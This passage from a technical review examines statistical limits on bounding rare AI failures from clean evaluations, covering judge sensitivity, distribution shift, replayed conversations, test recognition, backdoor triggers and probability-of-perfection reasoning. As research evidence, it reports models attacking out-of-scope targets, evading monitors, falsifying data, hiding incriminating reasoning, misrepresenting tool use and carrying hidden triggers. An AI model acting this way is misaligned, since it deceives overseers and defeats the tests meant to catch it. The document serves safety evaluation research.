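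Planted cases also need to resemble what the tested model would write if it failed. Eiras and colleagues found that judges did worse on harmful responses rewritten as stories, so a judge that catches every plainly worded recipe may still miss one in a story. Planted cases can come from earlier failures, from another model with its safety training removed, or from people writing in several styles. If the judge's sensitivity varies by style and nobody knows which style the model would use, the lowest figure is the safe one to put in the formula.

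There may be no real examples of the most serious behaviour to plant. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a monitor that grades coding agents' actions from 0 to 4, with 4 reserved for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. Every 4 it has given was either a false alarm or in an artificial case that OpenAI created to check it. In a simulation with 54,218 coding tasks, Astra received no 4s. If the trials were independent and the monitor perfect, the upper limit on the rate of such actions would be about one in 18,000 tasks. If the monitor catches only half of them, the limit rises to about one in 9,000. The evidence for the monitor's sensitivity comes entirely from artificial examples.

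A judge's sensitivity can also fall when the tested model changes. Many judges for deception read the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before an answer, and Williams and colleagues warn that this works only while the reasoning reveals what the model is doing. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Astra also sometimes evaded monitors when researchers instructed it to. Planted cases from an older model may therefore overstate the judge's sensitivity on the new one.

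*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives a formula for a detector that both misses cases and raises false alarms. If q is the share of outputs flagged, f is the false-alarm rate and s is the share of real failures the detector flags, the estimated failure rate is (q − f)/(s − f). When nothing is flagged, the estimate is negative for any f above zero, so the formula cannot give an upper limit. It does suggest a way to check the judge. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs should produce about five false alarms in 520 trials, and has about a 0.5% chance of producing none. If such a judge flags nothing, it may not be working as it did when the evaluator measured its error rates.

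### Inputs that differ from real use

OpenAI tested whether Astra would cheat on extremely hard hacking exercises by attacking a computer service that was not part of the task. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the service in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. The UK government's AI Security Institute then gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in two of 500 when they ruled out using it more explicitly. OpenAI warned that finding no attacks in its test did not show that Astra would respect every restriction elsewhere.

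Kaur explains why more trials would not have helped. Suppose a model fails on every input of one kind and on no others, and that kind makes up a tiny share of the test inputs but nearly all of the deployment inputs. The failure rate is then close to zero on the test and close to 100% in deployment. A test that finds no failures cannot rule this out unless the evaluator assumes something about how the test inputs relate to the deployment inputs.

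One could assume that no kind of input is more than K times as common in deployment as in the test. The failure rate in deployment is then at most K times the rate in the test. If K is ten, 520 independent clean trials give a limit of 0.57% in the test and 5.7% in deployment. Alternatively, one could assume that the test represents all but a known share of real inputs. If it leaves out 2% of them, the model could fail on all of those, so the limit for deployment is 0.98 × 0.57% + 2%, or about 2.6%. Even with millions of clean trials, the limit would not fall below 2%, so beyond a certain point it is better to test new kinds of input than to add more of the same.

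Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, with 9,089 real chatbot queries to see how far the benchmarks are from ordinary use. On two measures of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. Some gap is expected, since most people don't ask chatbots for help with crimes. Kaur acknowledges that the benchmarks might still be close to what real attackers write, but knows of no large public collection of attacks that could be used to check.

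### Replaying real conversations

A developer that already has a model in use can test its successor on real inputs. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* announced such a method in June 2026, and Williams and colleagues describe it in detail. They randomly sample messages from recent conversations with the old model, remove identifying information, and keep each conversation up to the chosen message. The new model writes the next reply. An automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehaviour, and other models follow fixed instructions to grade each reply for known kinds. After release, the researchers run the same graders on real traffic and compare the rates of misbehaviour with those in the test.

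The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The sample left out business customers, traffic through the developer interface, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data for improving models, so the results apply most directly to the conversations that remained.

For GPT-5.4, the researchers publicly registered forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They filed the first set on March 6, 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and filed a second set on April 20, which is the set they published. By then the model had been released, but no one on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day.

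The table shows six of the 20 forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed after release | Rate for GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25.0 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 65.0 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 63.4 | 56.0 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 127.2 | 322.3 | 267.7 |
| Supporting extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 | 0.9 |
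| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 11.0 |

OpenAI reports that the median forecast across the releases was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4, which was too low by a factor of 21, was for *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser to do a calculation while behaving as if it had searched for something. Twelve of the 20 forecasts were too low and seven were too high.

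The researchers compared their simulation's forecasts with those of two simpler methods. The first assumed that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation did no better than this overall, partly because many rates hardly changed. The accuracy measure also gave most weight to common behaviours, and the simulation did much better on lying about tools but much worse on made-up facts, so the two differences almost exactly cancelled out. The second method extrapolated from OpenAI's usual tests on difficult prompts. The simulation did better than this in the final analysis (p = 0.047), but the researchers had corrected an error in the competing forecasts after seeing the outcomes, and they do not treat the result as confirmed. With the forecasts filed before release, neither comparison was statistically significant.

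The simulation predicted the direction of large changes better than the tests on difficult prompts did. Across the three most recent releases, 13 of the rates that both methods covered changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and the tests predicted seven.

To find out where the errors came from, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own deployment. The largest errors remained, so they came mainly from differences between the simulated and real set-ups rather than from changes in what people asked. With a perfect set-up, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI has since fixed what the researchers think was the main cause, a difference in how they generated the replies.

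These errors matter when a behaviour never appears in the simulation. With a perfect judge, finding no cases in 200,000 independent replies would give an upper limit on the rate of about one in 67,000. If the simulation makes the behaviour look 21 times rarer than it is, as it did for calculator hacking, the true rate could be as high as one in 3,200.

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 conversations would contain one case on average. The bound is weaker for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody thought of in advance. Williams and colleagues calculated that their audit of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations could rule out new kinds that occurred more than about once in 35,000, a rate that would produce 20 cases on average. The calculation assumes that the audit never misses a behaviour with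 ten or more cases in the sample, but there is little evidence for this. The audit found nothing new in GPT-5.4. When the researchers applied it to a simulation of GPT-5.1, it found calculator hacking, the only new kind they know of in that period. Calculator hacking was fairly common, so this does not show that the audit would find a behaviour with only ten cases.

Replayed conversations also miss problems that develop as a user and the new model respond to each other, because the researchers simulate only one reply at a time. However, early experiments with several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. Users may also ask different things of a more capable model or one with new tools. Real use changes even without a new model. For a typical behaviour, the rate varied more from week to week within one release than from one release to the next, so a limit based on last month's traffic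 may not hold next month.

Outside researchers, who cannot replay private conversations, can use public ones instead. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 with older versions of ChatGPT. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. This is surprisingly good for conversations at least two years old, though the result may not hold for models from other companies.

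Agents are harder to simulate, because they change files and contact other services, and it would be dangerous to let an untested model do this on live systems. The researchers had another model simulate the response to each action. At first, a judge shown a real and a simulated run mistook the simulated one for real only 11.6% of the time. After they gave the simulating model the original run, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past responses and read-only access to online services, the figure rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce.

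### Models that recognise tests

Even a prompt on the right subject can be unrepresentative if the model can tell it is part of a test. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests. Williams and colleagues measured how easy this is by showing GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asking whether each came from real use or a test. It labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from each kind of ordinary test as tests. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions. GPT-5.2 labelled only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, so it could not tell replayed conversations from real use.

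A model that can recognize a test when asked may not think about being tested otherwise. GPT-5.2 mentioned being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of its chains of thought in alignment tests, depending on the test, and in 0.018% in real use. OpenAI also looks for *metagaming*, a broader category that includes any reasoning about grading or oversight, so it doesn't have to decide exactly what a model believes about its situation. In one of its examples, a model referred to both "the evaluation" and "the training environment" while working out how to get the highest reward.

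The evidence is less clear on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews conflicting results. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that openly available models' benchmark results changed little when the models mentioned being tested. In experiments from 2025, however, reasoning about being tested made models less likely to take covert actions. Researchers have also trained models on invented documents that describe how safety tests work. The models then scored as safer without ever mentioning a test, so a chain of thought that doesn't mention testing does not prove that the model is behaving normally.

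Awareness of being tested can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues that a single rate of awareness is misleading because different beliefs about a test have different effects, and that a model is more likely to comply if it thinks someone is measuring its capabilities. Astra often considered that the UK institute's hacking exercises might be simulated. If it attacked outside targets only because it had correctly concluded that they were not real, the test overstated the danger. The institute has not yet established whether this was the reason.

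An evaluator can calculate how much this might matter by assuming the worst case, in which a model always behaves safely when it recognises a test. Only the unrecognised trials then provide evidence about deployment. If the model recognises 26.8% of 520 trials, about 381 remain and the limit rises from 0.57% to 0.78%. If it recognises 98.9%, about six remain and the limit is 39%. These limits are far apart because little is known about how often a model recognises a test without writing that it has.

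Recognising the test can also make the trials dependent. Kaur points out that if a model settles on one way of behaving whenever it detects a test, all its responses reflect that one choice. More recognisable trials then provide almost no new information about how the model behaves when it doesn't detect a test.

Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, faced this problem when testing Astra. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. It falsified none in 20,000 further runs whose prompts explained the harm inaccurate data would cause. Taken alone, the second result gives an upper limit of 0.015% on the rate of falsification with those prompts. But across Apollo's tests, Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41% of samples at one reasoning setting and 51% at the highest. Because of this and the short testing time, Apollo concluded that the low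 rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

Models can sometimes recognize a test even when it replays real conversations. When OpenAI replayed its employees' coding tasks with Astra, the model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. The original traffic came from several models, so part of the difference may be that Astra mentions tests more often in general. When OpenAI counted only tasks where neither model had shown awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, close to the 53% for all tasks. This gives some reassurance about the comparison between the two models, but it misses any recognition that the models did not express.

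### Behaviour with a hidden trigger

A model can behave safely on almost every input and dangerously whenever a particular feature appears. In the best-known demonstration, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. An evaluator who tested such a model with prompts dated 2023 would have found nothing, however many trials they ran. From January 2024, every prompt with the current date would have triggered the dangerous behaviour.

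Hubinger and colleagues put the trigger there on purpose, as did later researchers in work such as *BackdoorLLM* (2024), a benchmark of many such attacks. A trigger can also arise unintentionally. If a model has learned from its training data which signs mark a safety test, the absence of those signs could act as a trigger.

Srivastava calculates how badly a hidden trigger can mislead an evaluator. Imagine two models that behave identically except on inputs with the trigger, where one is harmful and the other is not. The trigger appears in a share ε of test inputs and a larger share δ of deployment inputs. With n random test inputs, the chance that none has the trigger is (1 − ε)ⁿ, and in that case the evaluator has no way to tell the models apart. Srivastava proves that any method of estimating the harm in deployment must then have an average error, for at least one of the two models, of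 at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)ⁿ

where L is the difference in average harm between inputs with and without the trigger, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the trigger appears in one test input in 10,000 and one deployment input in ten, and always causes the worst harm, then after 1,000 trials the error is at least 2.3 percentage points.

The proof is sound, but it assumes two models that differ only on inputs the test rarely includes. Srivastava acknowledges that it does not show that real models are like this. The formula also requires values for ε and δ, which an evaluator who does not know the trigger will not know.

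Srivastava's second bound covers evaluators who choose each query in light of earlier answers. It adds little to the rule of three, though it sounds more worrying because it seems to rule out clever searching. The proof places the trigger at random among all possible inputs, so every query has the same chance ε of hitting it. On average, the trigger is then as rare in deployment as in the test. With the same ε and 1,000 queries, the bound on the error is about 0.002 percentage points. Real triggers such as dates are not placed at random, and a skilled evaluator might guess them.

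A third result shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a saboteur could build a model with a trigger that requires a secret key. Anyone with the key could easily write inputs that set off the trigger, but an evaluator without it would have practically no chance of finding one. The result does not hold if the evaluator can get the function that checks the key, and it does not apply to accidental failures.

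Srivastava suggests using a *probe*, a detector that reads the model's internal activity and reports whether a trigger is active. The paper gives a formula for how many samples are enough to estimate the harm in deployment. For a probe that catches 90% of triggers and raises false alarms on 10% of other inputs, the formula gives about 1.5 million samples to estimate the harm to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. It assumes that the evaluator has samples of deployment inputs. With those and a reliable judge, the evaluator could instead run the model and count the harmful outputs, and a standard formula gives about 18,000 samples for the same precision. A probe is more useful when the judge can't recognise the harm from the output.

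Evaluators can also vary the features that seem most likely to act as triggers, such as the date, the language, the available tools and any sign that real users are present. Replayed conversations are a weak test for these triggers because they predate the release and cannot contain a later date or a tool that did not yet exist. Changing those details in the replayed prompts would fill part of the gap. Testing features one at a time is easy but can miss a trigger that requires several together, and even 20 features that are each present or absent have more than a million combinations.

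## Modelling prompts that never fail and prompts that rarely fail

When an evaluator samples each prompt many times and a few responses show the target behaviour, most prompts usually have no failures. The model may be unable to fail on some of these clean prompts, and may fail on others too rarely for the samples to include a failure. Statistical models can estimate how many clean prompts are of each kind from the pattern of failures across all prompts, but the estimates depend heavily on assumptions about very low failure probabilities.

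### The zero-inflated binomial

Suppose that a share w of prompts can never produce a failure, and that each of the others produces one with per-prompt probability p. The chance that a prompt shows no failures in m samples is

w + (1 − w)(1 − p)^m

This is the *zero-inflated binomial* model. The term w covers prompts that cannot fail (structural zeros), and the rest of the formula covers prompts that can fail but did not (sampling zeros).

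In a test with 200 prompts and 50 samples of each, where w is 0.7 and p is 0.02, an average of 140 prompts cannot fail. Each of the other 60 has a 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%, chance of showing no failures, so about 22 of them look clean. In total, about 162 prompts look clean, and each has a 13.5% chance of being one that can fail. Doubling the samples to 100 per prompt would lower that chance to about 5.4%.

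In practice, an evaluator has to estimate w and p from the counts. In this example, 38 prompts fail at least once, with about 60 failures in total, or 1.57 each. A larger p would produce more failures per failing prompt, and p = 0.02 gives an average of 1.57. At that rate, 64% of the prompts that can fail will do so within 50 samples. Since 38 is 64% of 60, about 60 prompts can fail and 140 cannot.

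Lambert (1992), in *Zero-Inflated Poisson Regression, With an Application to Defects in Manufacturing*, developed a version of this model for counts with no fixed upper limit. The data came from an experiment on soldering circuit boards at AT&T Bell Laboratories. Of 675 areas on the boards, 81% had no defects, but the most detailed ordinary model predicted only 71%. It also predicted too few areas with nine or more defects. Lambert proposed that the process moved between a "perfect" state and an imperfect one in which defects were possible. Statisticians later adapted the method to counts that have an upper limit, such as the number of failures in 50 samples.

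Lambert describes defects in the perfect state as "extremely rare" rather than impossible. Likewise, for language models, a good fit with w at 0.7 means that 70% of prompts fail too rarely to affect the data, but some of them might still fail once in a million samples.

Small datasets give poor estimates of the perfect state even when the model is correct. In simulations with 25 observations, Lambert's method gave good average estimates of the coefficients for the number of defects in the imperfect state, but its estimates of the coefficients for the probability of the perfect state were off by a factor of 4,500 on average.

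A *hurdle model* has one part for the probability that a prompt fails at least once and another for the number of failures such a prompt has. It does not divide the prompts with zero failures into those that never fail and those that rarely do. In the example, it would give a 19% probability of failing within 50 samples and an average of 1.57 failures per failing prompt. These figures summarize the test accurately but do not predict what further sampling would find. The zero-inflated model predicts that about 52 prompts would fail with 100 samples each, compared with 38 at 50 samples.

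### What the counts cannot separate

Suppose a share w of prompts never fail and the rest each fail with probability p. If a test takes one sample per prompt, the chance of no failure on a prompt is 1 − (1 − w)p, so the results depend only on the product (1 − w)p. A failure rate of 0.6% could mean that 30% of prompts fail 2% of the time, that every prompt fails 0.6% of the time, or that 0.6% of prompts fail every time. With enough prompts, taking two samples of each can separate these cases, but only if all the prompts that can fail have the same p.

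If no prompt fails in any sample, w = 1 and p = 0 each fit the data perfectly, and many other combinations fit almost as well. If 200 prompts are sampled 50 times each without a failure, the usual 95% limit still allows 30% of prompts to fail once in 1,000 samples, or 1.5% to fail every time. Fitting the model cannot distinguish these possibilities, because the estimate of p comes from prompts that fail, and none did.

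The assumption that p is the same for every prompt that can fail is also unrealistic. A common alternative is to let p vary between prompts according to a *beta distribution*. This is a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1, with two parameters, a and b, and an average of a/(a + b). The failure counts then follow the beta-binomial model, with the samples from one prompt as a group. When a is below 1, many prompts have failure probabilities very close to zero, but none is exactly zero. The chance that a prompt shows no failures is given by the formula for related prompts, with a/(a + b) in place of p and a + b in place of S.

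With a = 0.32 and b = 53, this model has the same average failure rate as the zero-inflated example, 0.6%. The table shows the expected number of prompts, out of 200, that would have a given number of failures in 50 samples under each model. The last column shows how many would be expected to fail at least once in 1,000 samples.

| Model | No failures | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 or more | Fail within 1,000 samples |
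|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of prompts can never fail | 162 | 22 | 11 | 4 | 1 | 60 |
| Every prompt can fail | 162 | 25 | 8 | 3 | 2 | 123 |

An evaluator with 200 prompts could not reliably tell these two models apart. Even if 70% of prompts could never fail, the data would typically favour the model that includes such prompts by only about three to one. Yet only that model allows any prompt to be completely safe, and by 1,000 samples the two models' predictions of how many prompts will have failed differ by a factor of two.

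More sampling would help distinguish these two models. At 200 samples per prompt, the zero-inflated model predicts 59 failing prompts and the beta-binomial predicts 79. But if the count stopped at 59, a different distribution without true zeros might still fit by giving the remaining prompts failure probabilities too low to show up in 200 samples.

### The same problem in occupancy models

Ecologists use *occupancy models* to estimate how many sites a species lives in when observers sometimes miss it. A site corresponds to a prompt, a visit to a sample, and a detection to a failure. *Estimating Site Occupancy Rates When Detection Probabilities Are Less Than One* (MacKenzie, Nichols and colleagues, 2002) applied such a model to American toads in Maryland. Volunteers visited 29 wetland sites an average of about nine times each and heard toads at 34% of them. The estimated share of sites where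 toads lived was 49%, with a standard error of about 13 percentage points.

MacKenzie and colleagues also tested their method on simulated data. It worked reasonably well when each visit to an occupied site had at least a 30% chance of detecting the species and there were at least five visits. When detection was less likely, the estimated share of occupied sites was sometimes close to 100%, with a very small calculated standard error that made the bad estimate look precise.

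Five visits to an occupied site, each with a 30% chance of detection, give an average of 1.5 detections. An evaluator needs 15,000 samples to get the same average number of failures from a prompt that fails once in 10,000 samples. This is possible for short responses, but expensive for a large set of prompts or long agent runs.

Differences in detection between sites cause more trouble. *Site Occupancy Models with Heterogeneous Detection Probabilities* (Royle, 2006) analysed records of five bird species from 11 visits to 50 stops along a route. Observers saw tree swallows at 58% of the stops. A model with the same chance of detection at every occupied stop estimated that swallows were present at 59%, but it fitted the data badly. Three models that let detection vary fitted about equally well and gave estimates of 67%, 78% and, with a beta distribution, 92%. For some of the other species,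 the models gave similar estimates.

Royle then gave an example with five visits per site and a species present at 75% of sites. A beta model with the species at 91% of sites predicted almost exactly the same data. With 200 sites, a statistical test would reject this wrong model only 5% of the time, which is how often it would reject a correct one. Increasing the visits to 10 or 20 generally helped only a little. Raising the chance of detection helped more, because the models then gave similar answers even when it was impossible to tell from the data which was right.

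An evaluator can use stronger attacks to raise per-prompt failure probabilities. If the prompts that can fail then fail often, the distribution the evaluator assumes matters less. However, the result applies to the attacked prompts, not the originals.

Ignoring the variation leads to an error in the unsafe direction, because it makes us underestimate how many prompts can fail. *On site occupancy models with heterogeneity* shows that a statistical model with a single detection probability underestimates how many sites are occupied when detection varies. The same happens in a safety test because most observed failures come from the prompts that fail most easily. A single failure rate estimated from them is too high for the other prompts that can fail, so the absence of failures on those prompts is treated as stronger evidence that they can't fail than it is.

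False alarms push the estimate the other way. Royle and Link (2006), in *Generalized Site Occupancy Models Allowing for False Positive and False Negative Errors*, point out that standard occupancy models assume observers never report a species that isn't there. They proposed a model that allows for such reports, but *Improving occupancy estimation when two types of observational error occur* (2011) notes that their model cannot distinguish false alarms from real differences in detection between sites. Suppose that no prompt can fail and the judge wrongly flags one response in 1,000. Sampling each of 200 prompts 50 times would produce about ten false alarms, mostly on different prompts. We would expect the same pattern if every prompt failed once in 1,000 samples. Safety evaluators have an advantage here because a person can read the ten flagged responses.

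### Why more prompts do not solve it

Ecologists face a related problem when they estimate how many animals live in an area from how often they catch each one. They have to infer how many animals they never catch. Link (2003), in *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities*, showed that reasonable models can predict practically identical data from populations of very different sizes. In such cases, even very large samples do not show which model is right.

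Link (2004) explains the mathematical reason in *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models*, using the *moments* of the distribution of p: the average of p, the average of p², and so on. With m samples per prompt, the pattern of counts depends only on the first m moments. Making a share w of prompts unable to fail multiplies every moment by 1 − w. A distribution without true zeros produces exactly the same pattern of counts if it has the same first m moments.

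An example by Link appears in a reply to Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini (2006), in *On Identifiability in Capture–Recapture Models*. Translated into prompts with four samples each, it gives two possibilities:

- Every prompt can fail, and the per-prompt probabilities follow a beta distribution with a at 0.5 and b at 1.5.
- One third of prompts can never fail. Of the rest, three quarters fail 25% of the time and one quarter fail 75% of the time.

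Whether a third of the prompts are safe or none are, 49.2% show no failures in four samples, and the prompts with one, two, three and four failures occur in the ratio 28:18:12:7. We therefore could not tell the two cases apart from four samples each of a million prompts.

Holzmann and colleagues proved that the problem disappears if the analyst knows which family the distribution belongs to. Three samples per prompt are enough for a beta distribution, and 2k are enough if the probabilities take at most k different non-zero values. Link accepted the proof but did not find it very reassuring, because analysts usually choose a family for convenience and can't tell from the data whether they chose correctly. Link's objection seems to apply to language models too, since nobody has a theoretical reason to expect per-prompt probabilities to follow a beta distribution all the way down to one in a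 billion.

Some conclusions need no assumption about the distribution's family. Farcomeni and Tardella (2012), in *Identifiability and inferential issues in capture-recapture experiments with heterogeneous detection probabilities*, show that when the distribution is left open, estimates of the undetected share of a population converge to a lower bound. For prompts, this means the data can establish a minimum number of clean prompts that can fail. A safety claim needs a maximum, which the data can't establish because a clean prompt might always have a failure probability too small to detect.

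### Curves for repeated attempts

Language model researchers have come across these distributions when studying *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. In jailbreak tests, the problem is an attack and the solution is a harmful response. Sampling every prompt k times takes a lot of compute when k is large, so researchers try to predict how pass@k changes with k from fewer samples.

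Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, fitted a beta-binomial model to the number of successes and attempts on each problem. They used 10,000 samples in total per dataset and checked the model's predictions against 10,000 samples per problem. Its predictions were more accurate than those of earlier methods, which fitted a straight line to the logarithms of pass@k or sorted the estimated probabilities into bins. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) takes the same approach in modelling how often reasoning models finish with a correct answer, adding a beta-binomial layer to account for differences between questions that its main model misses.

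The method assumes that every prompt has a failure probability strictly between 0 and 1, which rules out prompts that never fail. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that if these probabilities follow a beta distribution, the share of prompts that have not yet failed after k attempts shrinks in proportion to k^(−a) when k is large. With a at 0.32, each tenfold increase in attempts roughly halves that share, and every prompt eventually fails. If a share w of prompts can never fail, the share that have failed levels off at 1 − w instead.

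A beta-binomial model can accurately predict how the share of prompts that fail will grow over the next range of attempts and still be wrong about how many would eventually fail. The comparison by Kazdan and colleagues supports using the model up to thousands of attempts. It does not show whether a prompt that has not failed in 10,000 samples would fail within a billion. An evaluator who wants to extrapolate further can fit the model with and without a share of prompts that never fail, and report both predictions. If the predictions differ widely, the data are too limited to show how many prompts would eventually fail.

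Kazdan and colleagues also propose drawing more samples on the problems with the fewest successes. Their formula for the best allocation, under a simpler estimator, gives the most samples to problems with a success probability of about 1/(2k), or one in 2,000 for k = 1,000. Nobody knows beforehand which problems these are, so the method samples whichever seem hardest. In simulations it helped most when there were many easy problems and a few very hard ones, but the researchers found it difficult to isolate the benefit on real datasets.

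In the 200-prompt example, an evaluator could stop sampling the 38 prompts that have already failed and divide another 10,000 samples among the 162 that have not. If a prompt still had no failures after that, the chance that it can fail would be about 4.3%, down from 13.5%. Dividing the samples equally among all 200 prompts would lower the chance to 5.4%. Both reductions depend on the zero-inflated model being right.

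### Prior belief in a rate of exactly zero

The same question arises for the model as a whole. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that its failure rate on some distribution of inputs is exactly zero. After n clean trials, the odds in favour of zero are

1 / ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ f(p) dp

where p is now the failure rate and f(p) describes how plausible each non-zero rate was before the test. The integral is the average chance of a clean test if the rate is not zero.

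If f is uniform between 0 and 1, the integral is 1/(n + 1), so 1,000 clean trials give odds of 1,001 to 1 for a rate of exactly zero. The odds are only about 1.6 to 1 if f is instead *log-uniform* between one in a billion and 1, meaning that the evaluator considers each factor of ten in that range equally plausible. The range spans nine factors of ten, and 1,000 clean trials rule out the equivalent of about 3.25 of them. That leaves about 5.75, and 9/5.75 is about 1.6.

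The table shows the odds in favour of zero for several assumptions about the non-zero rates.

| If the rate is not zero | After 1,000 clean trials | After 1,000,000 clean trials |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 1,001 to 1 | 1,000,001 to 1 |
| Log-uniform from one in a million to 1 | 2.2 to 1 | 63 to 1 |
| Log-uniform from one in a billion to 1 | 1.6 to 1 | 3.3 to 1 |
| Log-uniform from one in a trillion to 1 | 1.4 to 1 | 2.1 to 1 |

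The uniform assumption gives such high odds because it puts 99.9% of its probability on failure rates above one in 1,000. Under this assumption, 1,000 clean trials are strong evidence that the model cannot fail. But for a model trained to refuse dangerous requests, a rate far below one in 1,000 is quite plausible. The log-uniform assumption allows for such low rates, but its lower limit is arbitrary and affects the odds, particularly after a large test.

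### Probability of perfection

Engineers who assess safety-critical software call the prior belief in a failure rate of zero the *probability of perfection*. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, call software perfect if it will never have a critical failure, however long it operates, even if it has minor faults. They call a program "possibly perfect" when it is simple enough, and engineers have analysed it thoroughly enough, to make perfection believable. The evidence could include a precise specification, a mathematical proof that the program meets it, and tests without failures.

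Confidence that a system has no faults is useful because it does not weaken as use increases. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) gives the example of a system that must handle 10,000 demands. To be 90% sure that it will handle them all without failing, an assessor could show either that its failure rate is at most about one in 100,000 or that there is a 90% chance it has no faults. For a billion demands, the failure rate would have to be 100,000 times lower, but the same 90% chance of having no faults would still be enough.

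Strigini and Povyakalo ask how much a clean test adds to a belief in perfection when the assessor cannot say how likely each non-zero failure rate is. They prove that the least favourable assumption puts all the remaining probability on a single rate, then find the rate that gives the lowest chance of future clean trials. If an assessor starts with a 50% belief in perfection and sees 3,000 clean trials, the chance that the next 3,000 are clean is at least 83%. The least favourable rate here is about one failure in 3,400 trials, because a system with that rate has a fair chance of passing the test and, if it does, of failing soon afterwards.

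For a billion further trials, the guaranteed chance of no failures falls back to practically 50%. The system might fail once in ten million trials, a rate that would rarely show up in a test of 3,000 but would almost certainly cause a failure in a billion. Nearly all the remaining confidence comes from the original belief that the system never fails.

They also warn against assuming a uniform distribution for the non-zero rates, because it makes confidence grow very quickly after a few clean trials. The same effect produced the odds of 1,001 to 1. The assumption looks cautious because it implies that a faulty system fails half the time on average.

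Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015), in *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, study how far a clean test can raise the belief that software is perfect, meaning that it never fails. In one example, an assessor gives perfection a 50% chance, a failure rate above one in 1,000 a 5% chance, and rates in between the remaining 45%. In the worst case, all of that 45% is on rates too low for any test to detect. The probability of perfection then rises from 50% to 51.6% after 1,000 clean trials and to 52.6% after 100,000, and more clean trials would not raise it further.

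The result is very different if the assessor rules out every rate between zero and one in 1,000. A 50% belief in perfection then rises to 73% after 1,000 clean trials and to more than 99.99% after 10,000. Zhao and colleagues consider it unreasonable to rule out these rates entirely, and suggest a compromise in which the non-zero rates follow a smooth beta distribution with a single peak. With the original 5% chance of a rate above one in 1,000, the probability of perfection then rises to at least 59% after 1,000 clean trials, 84% after 10,000 and 98% after 100,000.

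This compromise works because it excludes distributions that concentrate near zero. Zhao and colleagues exclude them because the least favourable ones also concentrate near 1, which they think no reasonable assessor would believe. But a distribution that concentrates only near zero is quite believable for a language model, because safety training can make harmful responses very rare without making them impossible. The much larger increases from the compromise are therefore hard to justify for these models.

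It may be better to replace an exact zero with a rate very close to zero, as Strigini and Povyakalo suggest. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues call a system with such a rate "quasi-perfect" in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*. If a model's failure rate is one in a trillion, the chance of any failure in a billion uses is 0.1%, which is as good as zero for most decisions. But no feasible test can distinguish that rate from one in a hundred million, which would produce about ten failures in a billion uses. We still need something other than the number of clean trials to justify believing that the rate is low enough.

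Littlewood and Rushby's kinds of evidence are hard to obtain for a large language model, which is neither simple nor built to a precise specification, but easier to obtain for a simple safeguard around the model, such as a block on all network connections. Littlewood and Rushby prove that if either of two parts can prevent a failure, and one has a known probability of failing on each demand while the other has a known probability of being imperfect, the chance that the system fails on a demand is at most the product of the two probabilities. They cautiously assume that an imperfect part fails whenever the other does. The probabilities can be multiplied because whether a safeguard is perfect does not depend on which demand arrives. Two failure rates could not be multiplied in this way, because whether each part fails can depend on the demand.

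If a model tries to send data outside in at most one task in 1,000, and there is at most a 1% chance that the network block has any flaw, the chance that data gets out in a given task is at most one in 100,000. But an assessor is uncertain about both numbers, and the same mistake could make both too low. For example, an assessor who overlooks one route out of the system may undercount the model's attempts and overestimate how well the block works.

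## Estimating rare harmful responses by sampling from an altered model

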